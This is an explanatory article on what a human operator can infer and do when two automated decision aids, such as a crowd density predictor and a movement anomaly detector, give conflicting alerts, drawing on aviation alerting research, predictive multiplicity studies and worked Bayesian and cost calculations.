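# When AI decision aids contradict each other: conflicting recommendations and the human operator

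## What are the two tools, and what guidance is missing when they disagree?

A decision aid is an automated system that reports a state, raises an alert or recommends an action to a person who makes the decision. Pilots, doctors, air traffic controllers and control-room staff use them, and many now use several at once, often from different suppliers and running on different data. Sooner or later, two of these aids will imply different threat levels or actions, a conflict known in the aviation literature as dissonance.

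Aviation met the problem early. *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) describes how each cockpit alerting system had until then covered its own hazard, such as nearby aircraft, terrain or engine fire. When two systems covered the same hazard, they usually alerted different people; for example, pilots had one terrain warning and the controller on the ground had another. Newer systems then began giving overlapping alerts to a single operator, the person who monitors a process and must act on it.

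Crowd safety is heading the same way. For the Magh Mela, a pilgrimage fair in northern India that opens in January 2027, police plan to monitor more than 450 cameras from one command centre, with software that raises alerts for overcrowding and for suspicious people or objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered surveillance to bolster security and crowd management in Magh Mela 2027*. France allowed algorithmic video analysis for the 2024 Olympics. The authorising decree lists eight events that the software may flag, with excessive density and crowd movement as separate entries, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). French lawmakers have since extended the experiment to the end of 2030, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*.

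### The control room

In a hypothetical example, one operator works in the control room for an open-air concert in a city square. Most of the audience comes from a railway station through a long walled passage, which has a gate where it meets the square. The operator has two aids. A density predictor estimates and forecasts the number of people per square metre in an area. An anomaly detector flags behaviour that departs from a learned or specified norm. The operator can hold the gate, redirect arrivals from the station onto a longer route, or do nothing.

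The room is invented, but the choices are ordinary. Free Press Journal's *Nashik* reports that planners of the 2027 Kumbh Mela at Nashik, another Indian pilgrimage, expect their alerts to lead police to regulate entry, divert pedestrians or open alternative routes. Each of these takes time. *Crowd management solutions* (Duives, 2025) describes how a line of fencing is put up at a festival. Even with the fences already there, someone has to instruct the guards, who then walk to the spot, close the fences and turn people away. An operator who waits for the two aids to agree therefore uses time that the intervention also needs.

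Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person directs an automated process and steps in when needed. The usual measure of how much the machine does on its own is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level one the person does everything. At level two the computer offers a full set of options, at three a short list, and at four a single suggestion. At five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. From level seven up, it acts before telling the person anything. It always informs the person afterward at seven, only on request at eight, and at its own discretion at nine. At ten it acts without regard to the person.

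Most crowd tools fit awkwardly near the bottom of this scale because they supply information but no options. According to Duives, few working systems recommend or apply an intervention; most only sense, estimate and forecast, and a human analyst uses the dashboard to decide what to do. French law requires something close to this, since an alert may only indicate the event and cannot by itself justify a decision about anyone. But the same technology can sit much higher on the scale. *Smart AI-Driven Crowd Density Monitoring and Stampede Prevention System* (Rao, Kartheesan and Teja, 2026) describes a design in which a forecast over the limit can trigger gate controls automatically, which would put it around level seven. If the density predictor in the control room worked that way, the operator might discover the conflict only after the gate had shut.

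The ten levels also assume one person and one computer. They have no rung for a person supervising two machines whose outputs clash.

### From camera image to density forecast

The density predictor turns a camera frame into a count of people. One common method is to detect each person separately. Rao and colleagues use a detection network to draw a box around every person, then convert the positions of the boxes into a heat map. The other common method is to train a network to produce a density map directly from the frame.

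In a density map, each person becomes a small bell-shaped blob (a Gaussian kernel) whose total weight is one, so adding up the map over any region gives the number of people in it. Wide blobs blur a packed crowd together, so *Density Estimation and Crowd Counting* (2025) uses narrow ones to keep fine detail. It generates several maps of the same image, combines them according to how similar they are, and then discards every pixel below a cut-off value. That cut-off determines which parts of the image count as people before any question of danger arises.

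The next step converts pixels to metres. People far from the camera look small and close together, so the system applies a correction worked out when technicians calibrated the camera, which maps each image point to a point on the ground. Density is then simple division:

ρ = N / A

where N is the number of people in the region and A its area in square metres. Suppose the passage measures 200 square metres and holds 300 people. The density is 1.5 people per square metre.

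The next step is to forecast how the density will change. Rao and colleagues feed the sequence of recent densities into a type of neural network suited to time series, which projects the short-term trend. Others simulate the movement of pedestrians. Both methods depend on information the camera may not capture, above all how many more people are on their way. Duives gives the example of a square that can stay at 2 people per square metre for a long time without trouble, unless 40,000 football supporters are due in the next 15 minutes. She also warns that a good forecast is never a single number, because the inputs are noisy. A system should run many scenarios, but most current simulation packages struggle to simulate large crowds faster than real time.

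Last, the system compares the forecast with an alert threshold, the value a measured or predicted quantity must cross before an aid raises an alert. In the Kolkata police command centre, alerts fire where local density crosses a safety limit, according to Mint's *The Kolkata crush and mechanics of pandal safety*. Sources differ on where to set the limit. Duives reports that most Dutch events informally use 2 people per square metre. *SIMCD* (Bamaqa, Sedky and colleagues, 2022), a paper on simulated crowd data, treats densities of up to two or three as low risk and densities above four as high risk. A crowd at 2.5 people per square metre would trigger an alert under the Dutch convention but count as low risk under the *SIMCD* one.

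If the density predictor forecasts 1.8 people per square metre in the passage in ten minutes and the threshold is 2, it raises no alert. The operator learns only that the expected density in the area the cameras cover is below a threshold somebody chose. The forecast doesn't show which way people are moving, whether they are pushing, whether they can get out, or what mood they are in. Bamaqa and colleagues point out that the density in a critical situation is sometimes similar to the density in a safe one, and that a given density matters more when people walk against each other. To gauge mood, *Monitor the crowd*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, suggests looking at social media.

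An aid may also be silent because it lacks the data it needs. After crowding difficulties at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, the French railway SNCF checked why its software had raised no density alert. None of the cameras set up for density was pointed where it could have detected overcrowding. Even a view of the crowd does not guarantee an alert. In *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026), a drone-based congestion indicator caught every dangerous frame in one scene but never fired in another.

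### From tracked motion to an abnormality score

The anomaly detector may use the same cameras, but it keeps different information from them. *Crowd Scene Anomaly Detection in Online Videos* (2024) describes a typical sequence. The software detects people and tracks them from frame to frame, corrects the geometry so that positions correspond to real places, extracts each person's motion, and then looks for anomalies.

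To do that it needs a norm. Designers can write one down: nobody walks against the main flow, say. They can also choose a quantity that should stay small. Rao and colleagues compute how much individual velocities vary around the average:

σ² = (1/N) Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the velocity of person i and v̄ is the mean velocity of the group. The value is near zero when everyone walks together and grows when some people stop while others keep going. Alternatively, designers train a model on footage of ordinary movement and use it to score new footage by how poorly it fits the model.

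In a simplified example, people in the passage on a normal evening walk towards the square at an average of 1.2 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Tonight, one cluster is drifting back towards the station at 0.3 metres per second. Its velocity differs from the average by 1.5 metres per second, or five standard deviations, so the detector raises an alert if its threshold is three. Real detectors combine many more features, but like the density predictor, they raise an alarm when a score exceeds a limit.

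The score measures how unusual behaviour is, which is only a loose proxy for danger. People stop and turn around for a street act as well as for a blocked exit. Bamaqa and colleagues note that normal behaviour also differs between occasions, such as a political protest and a music festival. The model can also score a dangerous situation as normal, and this error is easy to miss. If the passage was uncomfortably tight on every evening in the training footage, the model will have learned to treat that crowding as normal.

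The functions of the two aids can also overlap. Bamaqa and colleagues built their data around two kinds of anomaly, walking against the flow and high density, so a detector trained on it would also respond to crowding. The anomaly detector in the control room here uses only motion.

Alerts often give the operator very little information. *SUNDUS* (Hosawi and Stone, 2025) discusses OMAR, a system that helps camera operators track crowds. When OMAR finds something odd, it marks the spot and displays a short message that it has detected an anomaly. The paper describes such alerts as technically valid but vague, hard to verify, and often ignored. It is a design proposal and reports no experiment, so it describes the problem without measuring it. The French system at least named the type of event, but it did not display why it had raised the alert. The Comité d'évaluation counted this omission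 among the features that affected the system's performance.

Both aids in the control room therefore supply status information, which describes the situation, rather than commands, which tell the operator what to do. In Kuchar's example of cockpit alerts, "Terrain" is status and "Pull Up" is a command. With only status information, the operator has to work out the action alone, separately for each aid.

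### Four combinations and a missing rule

Each aid either raises an alert or does not, which gives four possible states of the desk.

| Density predictor | Anomaly detector | What the operator has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | No alert | Forecast density and movement are both within limits, or both aids have missed something |
| Alert | Alert | Two grounds for concern, possibly about different places, with no guarantee that one action answers both |
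| Alert | No alert | The area will fill up, but people are still moving normally |
| No alert | Alert | There should be enough room, but people are moving strangely |

The first row shows a normal evening. In the bottom two rows, the operator faces a conflict over the threat level. The passage in the example belongs in the last row because its expected density is 1.8 people per square metre and a cluster is walking the wrong way.

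In many settings there is likely a guidance gap, meaning that the operator has the aids' outputs but no rule, training or evidence for deciding what to do when they disagree. Kuchar argued in 1998 that if one system indicates a hazard and the other does not, the operator must have some basis for deciding which to believe, and that training in how each system behaves can supply it.

In his own example, pilots know how to interpret one kind of disagreement but not others. The Ground Proximity Warning System (GPWS) warns pilots that they are about to hit terrain. An enhanced version, EGPWS, works independently with different sensor information and was designed to alert first. Pilots learn this order, so when only EGPWS alerts, they know that a GPWS alert will probably follow if they do nothing. But the sequence can fail. An error in the terrain database could make GPWS alert first, and the pilot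 may then not fully trust it. Or threatening terrain could appear on the EGPWS display while GPWS stays quiet throughout, leaving the pilot to guess. Kuchar was particularly worried about one system raising its hazard level while the other lowers it, since the pilot then has to decide which trend is real.

A comparable rule for the concert might read, "Movement alerts in the passage can come several minutes before density alerts, so on a movement alert alone, send a steward to look and get the station route ready." Even if this isn't a good rule, the operator would at least know what the combination means. Actual training seems to focus on how to use the software. Paris police operators in the French experiment had a two-hour module, which, according to the Comité d'évaluation, covered configuring the detection cases and keeping the event log. Staff of the Paris transport operator RATP had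 about an hour each. Neither description mentions conflicting detections.

There is also little evidence about how much weight to give an aid's silence. A control room would need to know how often the aid stays silent during a real event, which requires people to watch all the footage and note what the software missed. The Comité d'évaluation asked for such checks on samples, but only some operators provided them, and only occasionally. The person at the desk can't go with the majority either, because two aids that disagree are always evenly split. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a near-even split among five AI advisers created uncertainty and undermined people's decisions.

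The cockpit comparison applies only in part. Kuchar analyzed only systems that share responsibility for one category of hazard, and left out how to rank, say, an engine fire against approaching terrain. The two crowd aids share a hazard only partly. The cluster walking back might be the first sign of a crush, in which case the density predictor is contradicting the detector about the same danger. It might also be a group of friends who forgot their tickets, or people getting away from a fight, in which case density is not the issue. The alert does not distinguish between these cases, so an operator in the last row of the table has to work out whether the aids disagree about the same danger before choosing between them.

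### When both aids warn

In the second row of the table, both tools raise an alarm, but the alarms can support opposite actions. Suppose the density predictor forecasts that the square will pass 2 people per square metre within ten minutes, and the anomaly detector detects people in the passage turning back while others press forward. The forecast is a reason to keep the gate closed so that the square doesn't fill, but the movement alert is a reason to open it, because the people in the passage need somewhere to go. Redirecting new arrivals at the station would eventually help with both problems, but it wouldn't help the people already in the passage.

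Duives raises a similar worry about fully automatic crowd management, where a system might handle the area under its control very well while a massive queue builds up outside the metro station. Kuchar considers a starker case in aviation, in which one system tells the pilot to climb and another says to descend. The pilot at least knows that these commands conflict. At the crowd desk, both aids report status instead of issuing commands, so two red indicators look like agreement. The operator can see the conflict only after working out what response each alert requires, and someone in a hurry may take the second alarm as confirmation of the first.

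Actions can also conflict without being opposites. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and commands a climb or descent. Kuchar imagines a TCAS command to climb arriving when another system's procedure calls for a climbing turn. Both actions involve a climb, but TCAS calculates separation assuming the aircraft does not turn, so a pilot who makes the turn may not get that separation. Holding the gate while redirecting people inside the passage back towards the station would have the same flaw if the redirection plan assumed that the passage was still emptying into the square.

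### Neighbouring problems

Disagreement between a person and a single aid has been studied more than disagreement between two aids. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes an air traffic controller who receives an AI recommendation and can accept, override or modify it. The controller weighs confidence in their own judgement against the system's prediction and its recent reliability. Missy Cummings' work on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and to ignore or not seek information that contradicts it, is also mostly about a person using a single aid. When two aids conflict, even an operator who defers entirely to automation has to choose between them, because accepting the density predictor's all-clear means overriding the anomaly detector.

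A single aid that offers several options is also a different case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a physician who tried an AI aid for sepsis treatment complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Operators at the crowd desk may well feel the same frustration. But the physician's options all came from one system, whose designers could rank them or show fewer. The control room's aids came from two suppliers, and quite possibly neither supplier has seen the other's product.

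Control rooms complain most readily about alarm overload, which is easy to confuse with conflict between tools. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that the French interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, defended the software as help for operators who face many screens and need an alert when something abnormal happens. But the Comité d'évaluation found that a single situation, such as maintenance workers in a closed area, could set off a series of alerts and force operators into pointless checks. It suggested a minimum interval between alerts, while noting that too long an interval would let some events go undetected. It also regretted that operators had no button to pause the analysis on a camera.

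Those remedies reduce the number of alerts, but they don't help the operator watching the passage, who has received only one. That alert conflicts with a density display that stayed silent.

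## Why do two working tools give contradictory advice?

Two aids can contradict each other even when both work as designed, though sometimes one has failed. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) identifies two major causes of conflict. One is a difference in logic, where the aids apply different rules and would disagree even with perfect measurements. The other is sensor error, which gives at least one aid a wrong reading.

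### Different logic and imperfect sensors

In the concert passage, the two tools conflict because they apply different tests. Even with flawless cameras, the forecast density would be 1.8 people per square metre, below the threshold of 2, and the velocity of the cluster walking back would be five standard deviations from normal, above the limit of three.

Sensor error can make two aids disagree. Suppose the operator has a second density aid with the same threshold and a camera at the other end of the passage. The passage covers 200 square metres and holds 410 people, or 2.05 per square metre. Umbrellas hide 20 of them from one camera, so one aid calculates 1.95 and raises no alert, while the other counts everyone and raises one. Tracking software can also record movement that never happened. If it confuses two people as they pass each other, it may record one of them as having jumped backwards.

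Every count has some noise, so errors this small don't mean that a sensor is broken. Close to a threshold, though, they can make two aids disagree. Suppose two density aids have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the true density is exactly at the threshold of 2, each aid has an even chance of raising an alert, so they disagree half the time. When the true density is 1.8 or 2.2, each aid is on the wrong side of the threshold about 2.3% of the time, and they disagree in about 4% of cases.

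The doctoral thesis behind this work, Song (2002), includes a way to compare how much each cause contributes. The comparison matters because each cause needs a different remedy. A better camera, for example, reduces sensor error but does not remove a difference in the tools' logic.

Running both aids on the same cameras wouldn't guarantee agreement either. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how one sensor fed many automated functions in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its false reading of the angle between wing and airflow lowered the captain's displayed altitude by over 200 feet and displayed speed by 13 knots. It also set off a low-airspeed warning and the captain's stall warning, and the mismatch between the two sides' speeds produced another message. At the concert, a smeared lens could have a similar but milder effect. The software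 would detect fewer people, lowering the measured density, and would keep losing track of others, which might look like erratic movement. The same smear would then make the density display look reassuring and the movement display look alarming.

### Two thresholds and a path between them

Kuchar's 1998 white paper shows the logic problem as a graph. System A measures one quantity, x, and alerts when x passes a limit. System B uses different sensors to measure another quantity, y, and alerts when y passes a limit. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, A's threshold is a vertical line and B's is a horizontal one. These lines divide the graph into four regions: neither system alerts at the bottom left, only A at the bottom right, only B at the top left, and both at the top right. A developing situation traces a path across the graph, and how fast x and y change relative to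 each other determines which line the path crosses first.

In the passage, let x be the forecast density, with a limit of 2 people per square metre. Let y be the number of standard deviations between the most unusual group's velocity and the norm, with a limit of 3. Early in the evening x is 1.2 and y is 1. If x rises by 0.1 a minute, it reaches its limit after

(2 − 1.2) / 0.1 = 8 minutes.

If y rises by 2 every three minutes, it reaches 3 after only three minutes, so for five minutes the operator has a movement alert but no density alert. At minute six, x is 1.8 and y is 5, as in the example.

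On another evening, an orderly crowd fills the passage faster. The forecast density and y both rise by 0.2 a minute, but the density reaches its limit after four minutes and y after ten. This time the operator has only a density alert for six minutes, even though the two aids and their settings are the same.

Another evening could start like the movement-first one, except that the cluster has only gone back to fetch a friend. At minute six the cluster turns round, y falls below 3, x levels off at 1.8, and no density alert follows. Before minute six the two evenings look identical on the screens, so an operator who must decide at minute five can't tell whether the conflict is an early warning or a false alarm.

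Kuchar's two terrain warning systems have the same problem. In terms of the graph, the designers of EGPWS tried to make every path cross the EGPWS line before the older GPWS line. They could not guarantee this order, so the pilot may still have to decide which system to trust.

Kuchar gives two reasons for installing a second system even though it may contradict the first. It may catch a danger that the first one models badly, and a new independent system may be simpler to certify than a change to one already in service. But the second system can only catch what the first one misses if the two sometimes disagree.

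Kuchar's worst case, in which one system raises its threat level while the other lowers it, is a path running down and to the right. In a crowd, both trends could be correct. Rao and colleagues measure movement by the variance of people's velocities, which is near zero both when everyone walks together and when nobody can move. If the gate closes and the passage fills, the variance first rises, because some people have stopped while others are still walking. Once more than about half have stopped, it falls back towards zero, while density keeps rising as the last arrivals close up behind the rest. From then on, a detector based on variance would lower its threat level as the crowd got tighter.

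A detector that compares people with a normal evening would do the opposite. Normal walking speed in the example is 1.2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a complete standstill is four standard deviations below normal and triggers an alert. The operator can't predict whether a detector will raise an alert without knowing which formula the supplier chose.

### Which conflicts are real contradictions?

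Tools can differ in their logic and data in several ways, but only some of these differences produce a true contradiction. A simple test is whether both outputs could be true at the same moment.

| Source of the conflict | Example in the passage | Could both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Forecast density is 1.8, and a cluster is walking the wrong way | Yes |
| Time horizon | A surge is under way now, and the forecast density in ten minutes is 1.4 | Yes |
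| Threshold | At 2.5 people per square metre, an aid with a limit of 2 alerts and an aid with a limit of 4 does not | Yes: they agree on the density and differ on how much is too much |
| Data | Two aids count 390 and 410 people in the same place at the same moment | No: at least one count is wrong |
| Assumed cost of error | Both aids put the chance of a crush at 10%, but one alerts above 5% and the other above 20% | Yes: they agree on the chance and differ on when a warning is worthwhile |

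By this test, low density with a sudden surge only looks like a contradiction. Suppose a passage 5 metres wide and 40 metres long holds 240 people, an average of 1.2 per square metre. A surge pushes 100 of them into the last 4 metres before the gate. Those 20 square metres now hold 5 people per square metre, while the average for the whole passage is still 1.2. Both the density figure and the movement alert are accurate. A density aid that divided the passage into smaller areas would detect the problem, though perhaps only once people were already packed together.

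Differences in the question each tool is designed to answer are probably the hardest to remove, because designers disagree about what should justify an alert even for the same hazard. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) compares three ways of preventing collisions between aircraft landing on parallel runways. The Precision Runway Monitor alerts controllers when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths. A NASA system projects the aircraft's movements forward and can alert when a near collision is possible within a set time. An MIT design simulates an escape manoeuvre and alerts when the probability of a collision during the escape reaches 0.001.

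An aircraft that strays into the strip with no other aircraft nearby would set off the runway monitor but not an alert based only on predicted collisions. Winder and Kuchar attribute such differences to each designer's intuitive priorities.

The crowd aids fit this scheme fairly well. An anomaly detector, like the runway monitor, alerts when conditions depart from normal, and a density predictor works like the NASA projection. Neither works like the MIT design, which at the concert would calculate whether there is still time to empty the passage safely.

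Some crowd software judges movement relative to density. *VelocityNet* (2025) presents an anomaly detector that sorts movement into halt, slow, normal and fast, then adjusts its scoring to the density of the crowd. Shuffling that would stand out in a half-empty passage might therefore score as ordinary in a packed one, and a density alert without a movement alert could mean that both tools are working as designed. Counts and walking speeds also don't measure the pressure between people, which matters a great deal. Once people are in direct contact, according to *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025), the mechanisms governing the crowd change radically, and forces can build up across hundreds of bodies.

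Even when both outputs are true, the operator may be unable to act on both. *Design and Evaluation of an Integrated Avionics Alerting System* (Dorneich, Ververs and Good, 2001) reproduces a pilot's report of a departure from LaGuardia airport in cloud. At about 1,000 feet, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) warned of traffic and then commanded a descent of more than 2,000 feet per minute. The crew obeyed and came out of the cloud at 900 feet, where the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) warned that they were too low. For a while the two systems broadcast "descend, descend" and "too low, terrain" at the same time. The pilot chose to climb and risk hitting another aircraft, because continuing to descend would certainly have meant hitting the ground.

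Dorneich and colleagues treat both alerts as valid, which they could both be, since TCAS detects aircraft, GPWS detects terrain, and both dangers can exist at once. But sensor error is also possible. According to the report, the TCAS target appeared directly on top of the aircraft's own symbol and stayed there, and the pilot never mentions seeing another aircraft. Even with a detailed account, it is hard to be sure which of Song and Kuchar's two causes applied.

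Conflicts over the cost of error are harder to see on a screen. Suppose a designer wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. If p is the probability of a crush, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm, the aid should alert when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which means whenever p is above F / (F + M). A designer who considers a miss 19 times as costly as a false alarm gets a threshold of 5%. One who considers it four times as costly gets 20%. At a probability of 10% their aids disagree, even though both have calculated the same risk. The operator sees one alert and one quiet display, with no sign that the difference comes from two people's views about the price of a false alarm.

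### Equally accurate models, different predictions

Two aids could still disagree even if they answered the same question about the same place and time, using the same data and threshold. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity when it admits competing models that are almost equally accurate but make conflicting predictions (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, 2019). *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same dataset can disagree frequently, because training often involves chance.

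Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Both start with a baseline model and the set of all competing models whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by at most a small amount, ε.

- Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases in which any single competitor contradicts the baseline.

Ambiguity measures how many predictions depend on the choice of model. Discrepancy is closer to the operator's problem because it compares two particular models.

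Their small example uses abstract data points, but video clips work equally well. Imagine 100 clips, with 25 each from the station end of the passage, the middle, the gate and the square. Model A gets all the station clips wrong and the rest right. Model B fails only on the middle clips, C only on the gate clips, and D only on the square clips. All four are 75% accurate. Yet any two disagree on 50 clips, so the discrepancy is 50%. On every clip, one model contradicts the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%. A buyer who compared only the accuracy figures would have no reason to prefer any of the models or to expect them to disagree.

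There is a limit to this kind of disagreement. When two models answer the same yes-or-no question, they can differ on a case only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error rate) + ε.

In the example, ε is zero and the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, which the four models reach.

Density forecasts are numbers, so two of them will almost never match exactly. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) addresses a similar problem by counting two risk estimates as conflicting only when they differ by at least a chosen amount. For a crowd, a difference of 0.05 people per square metre would hardly matter, but a difference of 1 could affect whether the operator closes the gate.

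### How often do good models disagree?

The closest evidence for density predictors comes from research on forecasting models. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets, which covered subjects such as weather, electricity demand and exchange rates, but not crowds. They kept every model whose error on validation data was within 5% of the best. From a typical starting point, the forecasts of at least one pair of these models moved in opposite directions on 84% of the steps. For a single fixed pair, the figure could reach 57%.

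Those figures describe extreme pairs, sometimes drawn from hundreds of models, so they overstate the disagreement an operator with two ordinary aids should expect. At a typical step, 20% of the models moved against the majority, so two models picked at random would move in opposite directions at most about a third of the time. That is still a lot of disagreement between models that a buyer could not tell apart by accuracy.

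The models also disagreed about when the peak would come. For electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models placed it on the same evening and 167 on the following morning. If two aids forecasting a crowd split this way, one would recommend bringing in stewards tonight and the other tomorrow. Albini and colleagues also found that the average gap between two forecasts gave little indication of whether they agreed on direction or timing. Two forecasts can stay close together while one rises and the other falls, so Kuchar's worst case could occur even with two good predictors of the same quantity.

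Other recent evidence is more reassuring. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test set. The models agreed this often even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts.

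Most disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the decision threshold, much like the density aids with noisy counts. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been high partly because they restricted the models in other ways, such as never letting a worse indicator lower someone's risk score. Two suppliers working separately would not share these restrictions unless the buyer imposed them. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement did not prove they were accurate.

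In medical imaging, the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. By the demanding standard that all 50 must agree, one set of blood cell models disagreed on 1.2% of images and one set of breast ultrasound models on 50%.

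Accuracy explains much of the disagreement between working tools. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule that two independently trained models should disagree about as often as a single model is wrong, provided that the models' confidence matches how often they are right. In their comparison of smaller and larger networks, they report accuracy of about 99% on blood cells and 85% to 89% on breast ultrasound. The larger networks clearly reduced disagreement only where they also improved accuracy.

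Older results from Marx and colleagues show how much measured ambiguity and discrepancy depend on the method used to search for competing models. Across eight American criminal justice datasets, with competitors at most one percentage point less accurate than the baseline, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On one widely used rearrest dataset, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. When they tried only variations of a standard method on the same data, they found ambiguity of 10% and discrepancy of 7%. A supplier who tests a handful of variants could easily conclude that the problem is smaller than it is.

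These results allow a rough estimate of how long two density predictors in a control room would conflict. Suppose each gives a yes-or-no warning every minute about the same limit being exceeded, and each is wrong in 5% of minutes. Over a six-hour event, the rule of thumb implies about 18 minutes of conflict, and the mathematical maximum is 36. Much of the conflict would probably occur when the crowd was near the limit, which is when the operator most needs a clear answer. The maximum doesn't apply to a density predictor paired with an anomaly detector, because they can disagree for the whole event without either being wrong.

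## What should an operator believe when one tool warns and the other does not?

A movement alert and a density display that shows no warning can both be accurate, so the operator can believe both and still not know how likely a crush is. To estimate that likelihood, the operator can choose a single event that both outputs bear on and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. In the concert passage, that event is dangerous crowding within the next ten minutes. The numbers in the worked example are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

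### One event, two reports

The calculation starts from the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event occurs, regardless of what the aids report. Here it occurs in 2% of ten-minute intervals. Each aid has a hit rate (the share of real events that trigger an alert) and a false alarm rate (the share of uneventful intervals that trigger one). The density predictor has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. The anomaly detector's rates are 0.70 and 0.10, respectively.

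The hit rate in this formula is the share of dangerously crowded intervals in which the detector raises an alert. A supplier is more likely to quote the share of odd movements that the detector spots, but that figure can't be used in the formula.

The example also assumes independent errors. Within the dangerous intervals, a miss by one aid makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, and the same goes for false alarms in the uneventful intervals. The rates can then simply be multiplied. If only the predictor warns:

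P(danger) = (0.02 × 0.90 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.0054 / 0.0495 = 10.9%

The numerator is the chance that danger is coming, the predictor catches it, and the detector misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that nothing is wrong, the predictor raises a false alarm, and the detector gives no warning.

Counting 10,000 intervals, of which 200 are dangerous, gives the same result for all four combinations.

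| What the operator sees | Dangerous intervals | Uneventful intervals | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warn | 126 | 49 | 72% |
| Only the predictor warns | 54 | 441 | 10.9% |
| Only the detector warns | 14 | 931 | 1.5% |
| Neither warns | 6 | 8,379 | 0.07% |

The aids disagree in 1,440 of the 10,000 intervals, or 14.4%, and both warn in 1.75%. In a six-hour event with 36 intervals, the operator can expect about five disagreements and will often see no joint warning.

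The third row is the passage in the example. The chance of danger fell from 2% to 1.5% despite the alert, because the predictor's silence is stronger evidence than the detector's alert. A movement alert is seven times as likely in a dangerous interval as in an uneventful one (0.70 against 0.10), but silence from the predictor is nine and a half times as likely in an uneventful interval as in a dangerous one (0.95 against 0.10).

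The alert still has some value. Most of the time both displays are quiet and the risk is 0.07%. A lone movement alert raises that risk about twentyfold, although danger is still unlikely.

This reasoning holds only if the predictor can detect the danger. At the Gare de Lyon, no density camera pointed at the right spot, so the lack of a warning from the predictor was not evidence of safety. If the operator knows that the predictor does not cover the passage, only the detector's alert is relevant, and the probability of danger is 12.5% instead of 1.5%.

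The base rate matters about as much. If dangerous crowding occurs in 0.2% of intervals instead of 2%, the chance of danger is 20% when both tools warn and 1.2% when only the predictor does.

### When is a lone warning enough to act on?

A probability of 10.9% doesn't settle whether to hold the gate. That depends on what acting costs and what it prevents. If acting costs C and averts a loss L, acting is worthwhile when

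p × L > C,

or in other words when the probability p is greater than C / L. A designer makes the same trade-off when setting an alert threshold, but the operator can make it with both outputs in view.

If acting costs one-twentieth of the loss it averts, the operator should act when the probability of that loss is above 5%. Only the predictor's lone warning meets that threshold. If acting costs one-hundredth of the loss, the threshold is 1% and either tool's lone warning is enough. The predictor's lone warning justifies action once the loss is about 9 times the cost of acting, and the detector's does so once the loss is about 68 times the cost.

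The table compares the total cost of different habits over 10,000 intervals. It counts each intervention as one unit of cost and assumes that intervening averts the whole loss.

| Habit | Interventions | Dangerous intervals without action | Total cost at 1 to 20 | Total cost at 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only when both warn | 175 | 74 | 1,655 | 7,575 |
| Act whenever the predictor warns | 670 | 20 | 1,070 | 2,670 |
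| Act when either warns | 1,615 | 6 | 1,735 | 2,215 |

Waiting for the aids to agree leads to about 50% more loss than following the predictor at 1 to 20. At 1 to 100, it is easily the worst of the three habits because it leaves 74 of the 200 dangerous intervals without action.

The rule works less well when it is unclear whether the action would help. Holding the gate could make things worse for people already in the passage, so it might prevent little harm or even add to it. The operator could also send a steward, which takes little effort. The steward can't stop a crush alone, but may be able to report from the spot in time to help the operator decide about the gate.

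### Errors that come together

It is convenient to assume that the two aids make independent errors, but this is often wrong. Suppose a busker sets up at the entrance to the passage. People stop to listen, the forecast density rises, and the standing group looks abnormal next to the people walking past. Both aids may then raise a false alarm, even if they come from different suppliers and use different cameras.

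With independent errors, both aids raise a false alarm together in 0.5% of uneventful intervals (0.05 × 0.10). Now suppose that shared causes such as buskers raise this to 3%, while each aid's own false alarm rate stays the same and the hits remain independent. Of the 9,800 uneventful intervals, 294 now produce two false alarms instead of 49. Two warnings then mean a 30% chance of danger, not 72%:

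126 / (126 + 294) = 30%

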